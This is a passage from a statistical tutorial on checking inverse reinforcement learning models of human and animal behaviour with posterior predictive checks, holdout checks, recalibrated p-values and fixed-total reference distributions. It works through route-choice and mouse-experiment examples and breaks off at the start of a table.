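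Likelihood can also fail to reveal a fault that a timing statistic would expose. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent on a 5 × 5 grid that tries to reach a corner but sometimes gives up and heads back. A hidden counter c increases by one each time the agent hits a barrier, and the probability of changing direction is 0.15c, up to 0.9. The model with memoryless switching had a log-likelihood close to that of the recurrent model.

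The number of barriers the agent hits before turning back would separate them more clearly. If the agent turns back only at barriers, it does so after an average of 2.9 hits, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and turns back at the first barrier 15% of the time. An agent with the same average but a constant chance of turning back at each barrier would have a standard deviation of 2.4 and turn back at the first one 34% of the time.

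In real data the analyst cannot see the goals, but autocorrelation gives indirect evidence of them. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally long routes every day. The driver takes the left route 80% of the time in one mood and 20% in the other, and the mood has a 2% chance of changing each day. A model with a fixed reward predicts no correlation between days, but the driver's choices have a correlation of 0.35 one day apart and 0.24 ten days apart.

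A habit of repeating yesterday's choice could also produce a correlation of 0.35 at a lag of one day, but the correlation would fade to almost nothing at a lag of ten days. The switch rate cannot distinguish such a habit from changing goals, because it depends only on successive choices. With 200 days of data, the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.07, so ten days is a feasible lag to check. If the data come from several drivers, the analyst should subtract each driver's average before computing the correlations. Otherwise, drivers with different but constant preferences will appear to have changing goals.

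Statistics at short lags are weak checks when the fit can already match them. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues modelled nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. Once a mouse was choosing well, the other spout became the correct one. The model's state consisted of the choices and outcomes of the last three trials. A model with one intention can match how often mice switch after each three-trial history, so the rate of switching after an error is almost useless as a check. Correlations at lags of more than three trials would be informative, as would the error rate at each trial after the correct spout changed.

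Zhu and colleagues settled on three intentions for these mice. Under the first, the mice mostly repeated rewarded choices and switched after errors, and they were correct 86% of the time. Under the second, they chose at random after an error and were correct 64% of the time. Under the third, they usually switched regardless of the outcome and were correct 56% of the time. A model with one reward function could match the overall accuracy of 74% but would not predict such long runs of good and bad performance.

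### Learning and fatigue

A stationary model treats all trips as interchangeable, so it predicts no difference between early and late trips at any θ, and the early–late difference has an R² of zero. Suppose the first 50 trips in the four-route example average 5.8 steps and the last 50 average 5.0. The overall mean is still 5.4, so the fit is unchanged. Under the fitted model, the difference (late minus early) has a standard deviation of 0.27 steps, so the observed −0.8 has a z-score of −3.0, possibly because the drivers were learning the roads.

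The thirsty mice in the labyrinth showed a much larger learning effect. All ten found the port within 2,000 seconds, but their first few trips to it from the entrance could take hundreds of steps. Late in the night, about 75% of these trips took the minimum of six steps. Under a stationary IRL model fitted to the whole night, a mouse would seek the port before it knew the port existed. The time to the first visit would probably reveal this error, but there is only one such time per mouse. The difference in path length between early and late trips uses many more trips.

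Splitting the data in half works well for gradual change but can miss a sudden one. Rosenberg and colleagues found abrupt improvements in at least five of the ten mice. At 1,380 seconds, one mouse began collecting water five times as often, and at 2,070 seconds it became five times as likely to take long, direct paths to the port. Averaging over mice would smooth out these jumps. The analyst could instead try every dividing time for each mouse and use the largest difference in rate as the statistic. The same search would be done in every replicated data set.

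Some of the best examples of such checks come from non-IRL models of behaviour. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, trained eight mice to run to a lit tower in a 6 × 6 grid, on four successive maze layouts. Their model chooses each move by a softmax over a weighted sum of straight-line progress towards the goal, progress along the shortest path, and avoidance of U-turns. The two progress weights can change with experience. Unlike an IRL model, it does not infer a reward that the mouse plans ahead to collect.

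The check drew one set of weights per mouse from the posterior, simulated that mouse's trials with the real sequence of goals, and repeated this 16 times. The statistic was the average number of steps beyond the shortest path on each day. The simulated learning curves closely matched the real ones.

Part of this match was almost guaranteed. Fitting a softmax model roughly matches the average progress per step, and with the experience terms it also matches how progress changes with the logarithm of experience. Excess steps depend heavily on progress per step, so the fit had already largely set the level and trend of the curve. The match is stronger evidence that the same few weights work on four different mazes. Sixteen replications are also rather few, because even if the model were exactly right, a real value would fall outside the range of the 16 simulated ones about 12% of the time.

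Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, fitted a different kind of descriptive model to the choices of 134 mice. The mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen, over an average of 24 sessions each. The model explains their choices by hidden states, such as ignoring the pattern or attending only to one side, and infers the number of states for each mouse. It does not include a reward. The time spent in a state follows a negative binomial distribution instead of a geometric one, which allows more regular durations.

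Bruijns and colleagues set the state on the first trial of each session to the one inferred from the data. The check was demanding because the model then generated its own states and choices, and its tendency to repeat itself depended on its simulated choices rather than the mouse's. They ran over 1,200 simulations per mouse and compared them with the data on the percentage of correct choices in each session and the percentage of rightward choices at each contrast of the pattern.

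Pooling all the contrasts hid a misfit in the rightward choices. Separating them showed that the model underestimated accuracy at full contrast and overestimated it at half contrast, because its contrast scale made the two almost equally visible. Refitting the model to 84 of the mice with a different contrast scale removed most of the misfit.

The model also tended to overestimate accuracy over a whole session. Bruijns and colleagues attribute this to mice getting worse towards the end, which the model often failed to reproduce even when it had inferred a state for poor performance. Subtracting accuracy in the first part of a session from accuracy in the last part would test this explanation directly. Also comparing accuracy across sessions would help separate fatigue, which should wear off overnight, from learning, which should mostly last.

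The rule for ending a session complicates this comparison. A drop in performance was one of the reasons for stopping, so even a mouse with constant ability would tend to do badly just before the end. If the replicated sessions are only matched to the real ones in number of trials, they will lack this dip, and the analyst may mistake the dip in the real data for fatigue. The simulation should apply the same stopping rule.

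## Check how feature counts vary between trips and between people

The fit matches each feature's average over the whole data set, but variation in feature counts between trips and between people can still reveal faults in the model.

### Spread, tails and correlations

If we measure a trip's extra length in units of two steps, the routes in the four-route example score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The observed variance of these scores is 0.61, and the fitted variance is 0.455. This difference reflects the same shortage of 6-step trips, and R² is again 0.17.

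How far the fit adapts to a feature's variance depends on how skewed the feature is. If its distribution under the model is symmetric, a small change in θ moves the mean but not the variance, and R² is zero. Counts of rare events are strongly skewed. If the number of tolls on a trip roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the variance has an R² of 1/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.83 for one toll in every ten trips and 0.20 for two tolls per trip. Dividing the variance by the mean solves this problem, because the ratio is about 1 for any λ.

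Sometimes the fit matches the variance exactly. A count that is always 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is its mean, so a fit that matches the mean also matches the variance. The fit also matches the variance of trip length if the reward includes both a constant penalty per step and a penalty that grows with each step as 1, 3, 5 and so on. Those numbers add up to the square of the number of steps, so the fit matches the mean squared length as well as the mean length.

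If the suspected fault involves a few extreme trips, the share of trips above a high threshold is a better statistic than the variance. However, the fit partly adapts to this share, as it does to the share of trips on the long route.

Correlations between features can reveal trade-offs that an additive reward cannot represent. Suppose drivers choose among four routes, which cover every combination of toll or no toll and difficult turn or no difficult turn. Of 100 drivers, 40 pay the toll and 50 make the turn, but only 8 do both. A reward with one weight for the toll and one for the turn matches both totals. It also makes the two choices independent at every θ, so it predicts that 20 drivers will do both. The observed correlation is −0.49, which has an R² of zero and a z-score of −4.9. Drivers may mind a second nuisance more than the first, or some may always pay to avoid the turn while others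 never do. On a real network, the road layout also correlates the features, so the analyst should compare the correlation with its replicated values instead of with zero.

### Features left out of the reward

The average of a feature that is not in the reward is one of the easiest statistics to interpret. Suppose the direct and river routes have 2 traffic lights each, the main road has 6, and the long route has 4. Drivers passed an average of 2.48 lights, and the fitted model predicts 3.16. Longer routes tend to have more lights, so the fit has partly adapted to this statistic (R² = 0.28). The ordinary z-score is −3.6, and the corrected one is −4.7.

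The corrected z-score is equivalent to a score test, also called a Lagrange multiplier test, of whether adding a weight for traffic lights to the reward would improve the fit. The z-score's negative sign suggests that drivers dislike traffic lights.

Brathwaite recommends checking variables that are not in the model. In his example, an analyst modeling who travels by bicycle could compare the observed and simulated numbers of cyclists in each district, even if the model includes no geography. For options without fixed labels like "bicycle" or "car", he suggests comparing the distribution of an attribute among the options people chose. Routes are options of this kind, so an IRL analyst could plot the distribution of traffic lights per trip in the observed data against the same distribution in replicated data. This might reveal a misfit even if the averages agreed.

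### Averages within a subgroup

With one set of weights for all trips, the log-likelihood gradient, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also derives, has a single gap between observed and expected counts for each feature, added up over the whole data set. If the analyst divides the trips into subgroups g, with n_g trips in each, the fitting equation is

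Σ n_g (f̄_g − E_g[f]) = 0

Here f̄_g is the observed average in the subgroup and E_g[f] is the model's average for the same trips. The gaps have to cancel, but none has to be zero. For example, if 40 trips in the rain average 0.9 steps longer than predicted, the other 60 must average 0.6 steps shorter.

The fit also matches a subgroup's average if the subgroup has its own weight. If the reward has separate step penalties for rain and dry weather, the equation splits into one for each, and both gaps disappear. The same applies when a person, a start–goal pair or an experimental condition has its own weight.

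With shared weights, the R² of a subgroup's average is the share of the feature's total variance that comes from that subgroup. When all trips have the same routes available, this equals the subgroup's share of the trips, which is 0.4 for the rain. Start–goal pairs usually differ more. Suppose 10 long trips each have a variance of 8 under the model and 90 short trips each have a variance of 1. The long trips contribute 80 of the total 170, so their average has an R² of 0.47, although they are a tenth of the data. The fit adapts much more to a long trip than to a short one, so a fault in the reward may be easier to see in the short trips.

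### Two people behind one average

Suppose that two drivers, A and B, made the 100 trips in the four-route example, with 50 each.

| | Direct | River | Road | Long | Mean length | Variance of extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 45 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.09 |
| Driver B | 5 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 6.6 | 0.41 |
| Both drivers | 50 | 28 | 2 | 20 | 5.4 | 0.61 |
| Pooled model's prediction for each driver | 21.1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 0.455 |

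The pooled model has one θ, so it predicts a mean of 5.4 steps for both drivers. Their observed means differ by 2.4 steps. Under the model, this difference has a standard deviation of 2√(0.455 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or 0.27 steps, which gives a z-score of 8.9. Swapping the drivers' names would not change the fit, so the predicted difference is zero at every θ and the difference has an R² of zero. Driver A's mean alone has an R² of 0.5, and the ordinary check on it gives a z-score of only −5.1.

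The split also shows that the excess variance comes from differences between the drivers. The variance between their means is 0.36 and the average variance within a driver is 0.25, which add up to the total of 0.61. Each driver varies less than the pooled model predicts (0.455), but an analyst who saw only the total might conclude that drivers choose more randomly than the model allows.

When the data come from several people, the natural statistic is the variance, across people, of each person's average feature counts. Checking each person separately also helps, because a few unusual people may barely affect an average. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulated 100 data sets for each participant in a learning task, using that person's best-fitting model. The average predicted learning curve was well within the error bounds of the real one. But in the individual curves, about three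 participants varied their actions more in the first five to ten trials than the model predicted.

People with the same reward can have different feature counts if they plan different distances ahead. Driver B, for example, might enjoy the river or might only plan one junction ahead. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assumed the same reward for all participants but let how far ahead they plan depend on the situation. Compared with a standard model, this raised the accuracy of predicted actions from 0.549 to 0.647 for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 0.629 to 0.718 for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The inferred planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. The standard model also used one reward for everyone, so the comparison does not show whether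 giving each person their own reward weights would have worked as well.

### Subgroup checks in a vehicle-choice model

Brathwaite's study of vehicle choice shows how subgroup checks can change a model and its forecasts. He started with a multinomial logit model by Brownstone and Train that had 21 coefficients. Most attributes, such as operating cost, had the same coefficient for all body types and fuels.

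In one check, he counted 835 choices of a regular car that cost 2 cents a mile to run, more than in 96% of the simulated data sets. This is weak evidence on its own, because his procedure checks the values of many attributes for each type of vehicle, and some counts will be this unusual by chance. But he found misfits for many attributes, and the pattern of misfits often differed by fuel and body type.

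He therefore expanded the model to 89 coefficients, giving most attributes separate coefficients by body type and fuel and letting the effect of price change at a threshold. The share of simulated data sets with fewer than 835 such choices fell from 96% to 86%. When he grouped the choices of sports utility vehicles by price relative to income, the number of groups outside the model's expected range fell from seven to two.

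Some of this improvement was almost automatic, because a separate operating-cost coefficient for each body type makes the fit match the average operating cost of the regular cars that households chose. That leaves only the distribution around that average to check. In cross-validation, which is a fairer test, the average log-likelihood of the held-out tenth of the data rose from −741.2 to −739.7, or about 0.003 per household.

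The forecasts changed more noticeably. Brownstone and Train's preferred model was a mixed logit, in which tastes vary randomly between households. It predicted that if the price of large petrol cars rose by 20%, large petrol trucks would have the biggest relative gain in market share, at about 8%. The expanded model predicted the biggest gains, of about 3% each, for small electric vans and natural-gas station wagons. We can't determine from the survey which forecast is right, but the difference would matter to a government considering a tax on large cars.

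### Replicating the same people or new people

A hierarchical model gives each person i their own weights θᵢ, drawn from a group distribution such as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The analyst estimates μ, τ and every θᵢ together. As a person's number of trips grows, the estimate of θᵢ moves from near the group mean toward that person's own best fit.

A replicated data set can contain new trips by the same people or trips by new people:

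| Replication | Kept from each posterior draw | Simulated afresh | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | μ, τ and each θᵢ | Trips | Whether the choice model describes each person's trips |
| New people | μ and τ | Each person's weights, then their trips | Whether the group distribution describes how people differ |

*Hierarchical Bayesian estimation of motor-evoked potential recruitment curves* (2024) models how muscles respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain. It used participant-level parameters to replicate the observed participants and population-level parameters to simulate new ones.

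Replicating data for the same people is a poor test of the group distribution. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, simulated five groups of eight measurements. Four of the group means came from one normal distribution and the fifth from another with a much higher mean. The observed averages were 1.56, 0.64, 1.98, 0.01 and 6.96. They fitted a model in which all five means came from the same normal distribution and used the largest average as the statistic. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.41. The check failed to detect the outlier because the posterior for the fifth group's mean was near 6.96, so the replicated data contained a similar outlier. In another example, with group means from a skewed distribution, the p-value was 0.38.

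Simulating new groups from the best-fitting normal distribution reduced these p-values to 0.13 and 0.12. Bayarri and Castellanos treat this method as an alternative to posterior predictive checking. In a comment on their paper, Gelman argues that it is very nearly a posterior predictive check with a more suitable replication, "the same hyperparameters but new groups". He would average over the posterior of the hyperparameters, μ and τ, instead of using a single best estimate.

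Gelman is right that the choice of replication explains much of the failure, but simulating new groups still uses the data twice. The outlier also increases the estimate of τ, which makes large averages look less surprising. Bayarri and Castellanos's preferred method removes the information in the largest average from the likelihood before fitting, and its p-value was 0.01 in both examples. They also simulated ten groups with log-normal means, fitted the normal model, and tested it at the 5% level. Their method detected the fault in 42% of data sets, compared with 6% for simulating new groups and 0% for the ordinary check.

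They found a similar pattern in real data on infant heart surgery at 12 English hospitals, where Bristol had the highest death rate. The p-value for the highest rate was 0.23 when they simulated the same hospitals, 0.03 when they simulated new ones, and below 0.01 with their preferred method.

### Which statistics test the group distribution

The variance between people was an excellent statistic for the pooled model, but it is nearly useless for a hierarchical model that estimates τ. Evans shows that in the normal case, with equal group sizes and a known variance within groups, the sum of the group averages and the sum of their squares are sufficient for μ and τ. Fitting the model therefore already uses the mean and spread of the group averages. They can reveal misfit only through the shape of their distribution, such as an outlier, skew, or two separate clusters.

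Evans's solution is to hold both sums at their observed values and simulate only the rest of the data. With this method, the chance that the largest average is at least as high as the observed one is only about 2% in the first of Bayarri and Castellanos's two examples and 1% in the second. For an IRL model, a similar statistic is the largest gap between one person's average feature count and the group's, divided by the standard deviation of the individual averages. The analyst would compare its observed value with its values for simulated new people.

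Evans recommends checking the model within groups before checking the group distribution. In IRL, this means starting with same-person replication and statistics that have a low R² with that person's own feature counts, such as river minus road for each driver. A person's average length would be a poor choice because θᵢ was already fitted to it.

Larsen and Lu use separate discrepancies for the two parts of the model, one comparing each measurement with its group's mean and the other comparing each group's mean with the overall mean. One of their five groups had an ordinary average but contained a single extreme measurement. When they predicted that group from the other four, the within-group p-value was 0.016 and the between-group p-value was 0.654, which correctly placed the fault within the group. Another group, which had an unusually high average, failed both checks. Its predicted mean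 came from the other groups, so its measurements were far from that mean even if they varied by a typical amount around their own. With this method, a within-group failure clearly indicates a problem within the group only when the between-group check passes.

The people in a data set may also be too similar for a group distribution to matter. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used hierarchical models for human participants and for groups of near-identical agents that ran the same language model with a fixed prompt. If such agents differ only by chance, a pooled model should pass a check on the variance between them, but it would probably fail the same check on the human participants.

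Checking each person separately produces many p-values, which Bayarri and Castellanos warn are probably highly correlated and hard to interpret together. Using the largest standardised gap across all people avoids this problem because it gives a single p-value.

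## Choose the data and the reference distribution for the check

In an ordinary posterior predictive check, the analyst fits the model to all the trips, then compares those same trips with simulations from the fitted model. To avoid using the data twice, the analyst can instead check the model on trips held out of the fit. Other remedies keep all the trips but change the reference distribution. The remedies differ greatly in how much computation they need and how much evidence they discard, and none of them makes an uninformative statistic, such as mean trip length, useful.

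### Holding out some of the trips

The simplest remedy is the holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues. Li and Huggins developed the same method independently and call it a single split predictive check. It has four steps:

1. Divide the trips at random into a fitting set and a checking set.
2. Draw values of θ from the posterior given the fitting set alone.
3. For each draw, simulate as many trips as the checking set contains, from the same starts.
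4. Compare T on the checking set with T on the simulated sets.

Both papers prove that the p-value is calibrated in large samples if T is roughly normal. The analyst doesn't need to know R² and can use one posterior for any number of statistics. For small data sets, Li and Huggins suggest fitting to 50% to 70% of the data. They estimate that this takes about half as much computation as the original fit, because there is half as much data. In IRL, however, most of the computation goes into solving for the policy at each θ, which takes as long for 50 trips as for 100. A holdout check therefore takes about as much computation as a second full fit.

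Splitting the data also gives up a lot of evidence. Suppose the analyst splits the 100 trips in half, and each half has the same route shares as the whole. The fit again predicts a share of 12.25% on the long route, against an observed 20%. With 50 trips in each half, the replicated shares have a standard deviation of 0.057, so the z-score is 1.36, compared with 1.92 from the ordinary check and 3.41 after correcting that check for R². The best split, with 42 trips for fitting and 58 for checking, raises the z-score only to 1.37.

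These z-scores are not quite comparable, because the ordinary one varies less than it should when the model is right. Suppose instead that drivers in general choose routes in the observed proportions, and consider how often a new sample of 100 trips would fail each check at the 5% level:

| Statistic | R² | Ordinary check | Half held out | Corrected for R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share on the long route | 0.52 | 47% | 31% | 92% |
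| Share on the direct route | 0.79 | 1% | 15% | 92% |

For the long route, holding out half the trips is worse than doing nothing, but it is better for the direct route, where the fit adapts more. The correction is far better than either option for both routes.

The result also depends on which trips happen to fall in each half. Across random halves of the same 100 trips, the z-score for the long route has a standard deviation of about 1.1, and about three splits in ten would reject the model. The analyst should therefore fix the split before looking at any results. Moran and colleagues point out another limitation, that T has to make sense when computed on part of the data.

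A strong prior can make a holdout check reject too often. In simulations by Li and Huggins, the false-alarm rate was too high when the prior supplied 10% or more of the information in the posterior and the true parameter was in the prior's tail. The earlier prior about drivers in a hurry, with a standard deviation of 0.1, carries about as much information as 55 trips, which is more than the whole fitting set.

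### Why held-out trips do not rescue a feature check

Mean trip length is a poor test of a maximum-entropy model, even on trips that were not used to fit it. A model fitted to one half of the trips reproduces that half's mean length, and the other half's mean differs from it only by sampling error, because both halves come from the same population. The gap between the model's mean and the second half's mean therefore averages zero whether the model is right or wrong.

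The model can only be wrong about how large the sampling error should be. With n₁ trips for fitting and n₂ for checking, the real gap has a variance equal to the feature's variance among real trips times (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The check expects the feature's variance under the model times the same factor. The sample sizes cancel in the ratio:

ρ² = variance of the feature among real trips / variance of the feature under the fitted model

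A two-sided check at the 5% level rejects the model with probability 2Φ(−1.96/ρ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Li and Huggins prove a more general version of this result for any roughly normal statistic whose average the model can match. For a fitted feature, their formula reduces to this ratio, whatever share of the data the analyst holds out.

In the four-route example, the extra length has an observed variance of 0.61 and a fitted variance of 0.455, so ρ² is 1.34.

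| Real data | Model | ρ² | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% direct and 70% river | Four routes | 0.46 | 0.4% |
| Any data that the model describes correctly | Any | 1 | 5% |
| The original route shares | Four routes | 1.34 | 9% |
| 65% direct and 35% long | Four routes | 2 | 17% |
| Overdispersed counts, mild | Poisson | 5 | 38% |
| Overdispersed counts, severe | Poisson | 201 | 89% |
| Cauchy | Gaussian | Infinite | 100% |

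These are large-sample rates, so more data will not improve them. A dataset of a million trips with the original route shares would still fail the check only 9% of the time. Data from drivers who vary less than the model predicts fail even less often than data from drivers the model describes correctly.

The Poisson rows come from an experiment in which Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model to counts from a negative binomial distribution with the same mean of 2 but a larger variance. In the most severe case, they simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes up to 5,000. With the mean as the statistic, the holdout check rejected the model for about 90% of the data sets, and this rate did not tend to improve with more data. The ordinary check rejected it for almost none. When they replaced the mean with the average squared count, both rejection rates approached 100%. Changing the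 statistic therefore raised the ordinary check's rejection rate more than holding out data did.

The last row is an example from Moran and colleagues that seems to favour checking a fitted mean. They fit a Gaussian model with known variance to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The ordinary check of the mean gives a p-value near 0.5, as it would for Gaussian data, but the holdout check rejects the model with probability approaching 1.

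This agrees with the variance ratio. The average of many Cauchy observations is as variable as a single one, so the means of the two halves stay far apart, whereas under the Gaussian model they would converge. If the Gaussian standard deviation is 1 and each half has 100 observations, the check rejects the model about 91% of the time. Moran and colleagues observe that the variance of the mean reveals the misfit.

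Trips on a finite map with a time limit can't have infinite variance, so an IRL feature check is usually nearer the top of the table than the bottom. An analyst who suspects the variance is wrong should check the variance itself or the share of 6-step trips, which already had an ordinary z-score of −2.88 with 100 trips.

### Many small splits

Li and Huggins designed the divided split predictive check to overcome this limit on power. The analyst divides the data into k equal groups, runs a separate holdout check in each, and tests whether the k p-values look uniform. This uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Too many p-values will be near 0 and 1 if real trips vary more than the model predicts, and too many will be near 0.5 if they vary less.

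In the Poisson experiments, this check detected every case, including counts that varied too little, except one where ρ² was 0.9. But it needs a lot of data. Li and Huggins recommend setting k just below √N, where N is the total number of observations. With 100 trips, that gives nine groups of 11, and the analyst would fit a reward to five or six trips in each. A rough calculation suggests that the check on mean length would need over a million trips to have an even chance of detecting a ρ² of 1.34, and tens of thousands for a ρ² of 2.

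It also takes more computation in IRL than in most other fields. Li and Huggins expect all the small fits together to take about as much computation as one large fit. But if solving for policies takes up most of the computation, fitting k groups takes k times as much as one fit.

On a small data set with obvious outliers, the divided check can miss a misfit that the single split detects. Two of Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light are far below the rest. Li and Huggins fitted a normal model and used the standard deviation as the statistic. The p-value was 0.94 for the ordinary check, below 0.001 for the single split, and 0.24 for the divided check. The ordinary check fails here because the fitted model matches the standard deviation of the data. The single split probably worked, as in the Cauchy example, because a couple of extreme values can make the two halves very different.

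### When held-out data are worth the cost

Held-out data are much more useful when a model has too many parameters for the number of observations, as in Moran and colleagues' regression, which had 100 coefficients and 50 observations. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each prior width.

The ordinary p-value stayed close to 0.5 at every prior width. Holdout p-values were roughly uniform when the prior was narrow and close to zero when it was wide. A prior predictive check also rejected wide priors, but only at greater widths than the holdout check did.

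The regression equation was correct throughout this experiment, and the only fault was a prior too wide for 50 observations. A failed holdout check on an IRL model could similarly mean that the analyst fitted too many weights to too few trips, even if the reward has the right form.

Moran and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that sorts words in *New York Times* articles into topics. As they added topics, the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5, but the holdout check began to reject the model at about 200 topics. In another experiment, they tested a model whose form was wrong, a linear model fitted to 1,000 observations with curved relationships. The holdout check rejected it in 63.2% of repetitions, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary check.

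The R² correction is unreliable for an IRL model with a very flexible reward because it requires regressing on hundreds of features or more. In that case, holding out trips is probably the most practical remedy, despite the loss of data.

### Removing the statistic from the fit

The partial posterior predictive check, which Bayarri and Berger proposed, uses all the trips but removes the information in T before fitting. It replaces the posterior with

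p(θ | D without T) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(T(D) | θ)

and then simulates and compares as usual. Dividing by the probability of the observed T cancels its influence on θ.

For the long route, T is the number of long trips, which is binomial with probability p² per trip. Dividing the full likelihood by the probability of T leaves the likelihood of the other 80 trips, of which 50 were direct and 30 had 6 steps. This lowers the estimate of p from 0.35 to 0.23. The replicated data sets then contain an average of 5.6 long trips, with a standard deviation of 3.0, whereas the drivers made 20. A z-score would exaggerate the evidence because the distribution has a long upper tail, but an exact calculation still gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.001.

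Robins and colleagues prove that this check is calibrated in large samples and detects small faults more often than the ordinary or plug-in check. But it is hard to carry out for many models, as Covington and Miller (2025) note. On a real road network, there is no formula for the probability of T at a given θ, so the analyst has to estimate it by simulation for every θ and every statistic. Reweighting the existing posterior draws would save time, but in the example there are almost no draws near the new centre, which is about 3.5 posterior standard deviations from the old one.

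Robins and colleagues show that a check that simulates only from the θ that best fits the remaining information rejects correct models too often, because it ignores the uncertainty in that θ. At an R² of 0.52, their formula gives a false-alarm rate of 17% for a nominal 5% check.

A partial check on mean length removes the information in mean length before fitting θ. Because mean length contains all the information about θ, only the prior remains. Moran and colleagues show that in such cases the partial check becomes a prior predictive check, which tests the prior and not the form of the reward.

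### Recalibrating the p-value

Another approach keeps the ordinary p-value and calculates how surprising it is. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) defines the calibrated p-value as the probability that a data set generated by the prior and the model would have an ordinary p-value at least as small as the observed one. To estimate it, the analyst draws θ from the prior, simulates a data set, runs the complete posterior predictive check on it, and repeats. Robins and colleagues instead simulate these data sets from the fitted model.

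An example from Hjort and colleagues shows why the scale matters. They take ten observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which has a normal prior, also with a standard deviation of 1. The statistic is the distance between the sample mean and the drawn mean. The ordinary p-value usually lies between 0.25 and 0.515, its maximum for any data, so a value of 0.2 would be quite surprising. With a much wider prior, the p-value is close to 0.5 for almost any data.

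Recalibration works on the long route because the ordinary check, though too lenient, still gives a smaller p-value as the number of long trips rises beyond what their total length implies. Ranking the observed p-value among p-values from simulated data sets therefore recovers nearly as much evidence as the R² correction does.

Recalibration cannot help when the ordinary p-value doesn't respond to the fault. In the Gaussian–Cauchy example, the exact p-value for the mean is 0.5 for every data set, and an estimate from a finite number of simulations differs from 0.5 only by chance. Moran and colleagues show that recalibration turns this random error into a perfectly uniform p-value for both Gaussian and Cauchy data. Both versions of recalibration also failed to reject the wide priors in their regression experiment.

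The amount of computation is a serious obstacle in IRL. If an ordinary check uses 1,000 posterior draws and the analyst repeats it on 500 simulated data sets, they must solve for 500,000 policies. The regression on feature counts requires solving for only one policy.

The version by Hjort and colleagues also requires a prior that generates plausible behaviour. They consider this dependence appropriate because they want to test the prior and the model together. But IRL analysts often choose a wide prior for convenience. In the four-route example, suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. In about 70% of the data sets drawn from this prior, the expected share of drivers taking the same route, either the direct one or the long one, is at least 96%. The check's behaviour on those data sets is of little help in interpreting its result for real drivers.

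### Holding the feature totals fixed

With deterministic transitions, the model makes all lists of trips with the same total feature counts equally probable, whatever the value of θ. The analyst can therefore compare the observed T with its values across such lists, without a prior, posterior draws or policies.

The same idea underlies Evans's split of the data into a sufficient statistic and a remainder. Battey and Reid (2026), in *Induced replication and the assessment of models*, trace it to Bartlett in 1937 and present it as a kind of prediction within the sample.

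The 100 trips in the four-route example contain 70 detours among 200 choices, so an analyst can simulate them with 200 cards. The analyst marks 70 cards as detours, shuffles all 200, and deals them into 100 pairs. Two plain cards are a direct trip, two detours are a long trip, a detour followed by a plain card is a river trip, and a plain card followed by a detour is a trip along the road. The total length of the trips is 540 steps in every deal.

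The expected number of long trips is 100 × (70/200) × (69/199), or 12.1, with a standard deviation of 2.28, so the observed 20 has a z-score of 3.45. The expected number of trips along the road is 22.9, and the observed 2 has a z-score of −5.1. Mean length is the same in every deal, so it can't be used as a test.

| Check on the number of long trips | Observed | Expected | Standard deviation | z-score |
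|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 of 100 | 12.25 | 4.0 | 1.92 |
| Half held out | 10 of 50 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.36 |
| Ordinary, corrected for R² | 20 of 100 | 12.25 | 2.3 | 3.41 |
| Total length held fixed | 20 of 100 | 12.1 | 2.28 | 3.45 |

The R² correction and the fixed-total check agree closely because both remove the part of T that the features explain. The correction relies on a large sample, whereas the fixed-total check is exact at any sample size.

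Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025), in *Post-Reduction Inference for Confidence Sets of Models*, caution that sample splitting can match or outperform conditioning when the split allows a test aimed at a particular fault and the conditional test has no particular target. This matters less here because the analyst can use the same targeted statistic in either check. Battey and Reid also warn that conditioning may have little sensitivity to faults in practice, and a poorly chosen T will perform badly with any reference distribution.

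On a real network, the analyst cannot directly draw a new list of trips with the same totals, but can produce one through many random swaps. If two trips to the same destination pass through the same junction, swapping the rest of their routes from that junction leaves every total unchanged. The swaps also preserve how often drivers take each exit at each junction, so the check can only detect whether drivers' choices depend on their earlier choices.

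In the layout with two successive junctions, for example, 48 drivers took the first detour and 22 took the second. Exchanging the second halves of trips gives an average of 10.6 drivers who take both detours, with a standard deviation of 2.1. In the data, 20 drivers took both, which is a z-score of 4.5. This check is Fisher's exact test, a standard test for whether two yes-or-no choices are related.

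Testing for other faults requires different moves, such as replacing a river trip with a road trip of the same length. Such moves may be scarce when the features are continuous. If a map records every street's length to the centimetre, two different routes will almost never have the same total length, so holding the totals fixed leaves hardly anything to vary. The R² correction doesn't have this problem.

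When transitions are random, total feature counts are no longer sufficient, because the log-likelihood of the causal entropy model includes the values V, which change with θ in a different way at each state. With a stationary policy, the number of times drivers take each action in each state is always sufficient, but there may be thousands of these counts, and holding them all fixed makes it impossible to test the reward's predictions for any of them. Battey and colleagues also note that sampling under such constraints often requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, which took too much computation for their application.

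Holding the action counts fixed still works well for testing the transition probabilities. In the bridge example with 24 closures in 30 crossings, the probability of at least 24 closures is about 0.0007, whatever the reward.

### What to hold out

If the analyst holds out data, random trips are only one option. The held-out data should differ from the fitting data in the respects that the analyst wants the model to generalise across.

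| Claim about the model | What to hold out |
|---|---|
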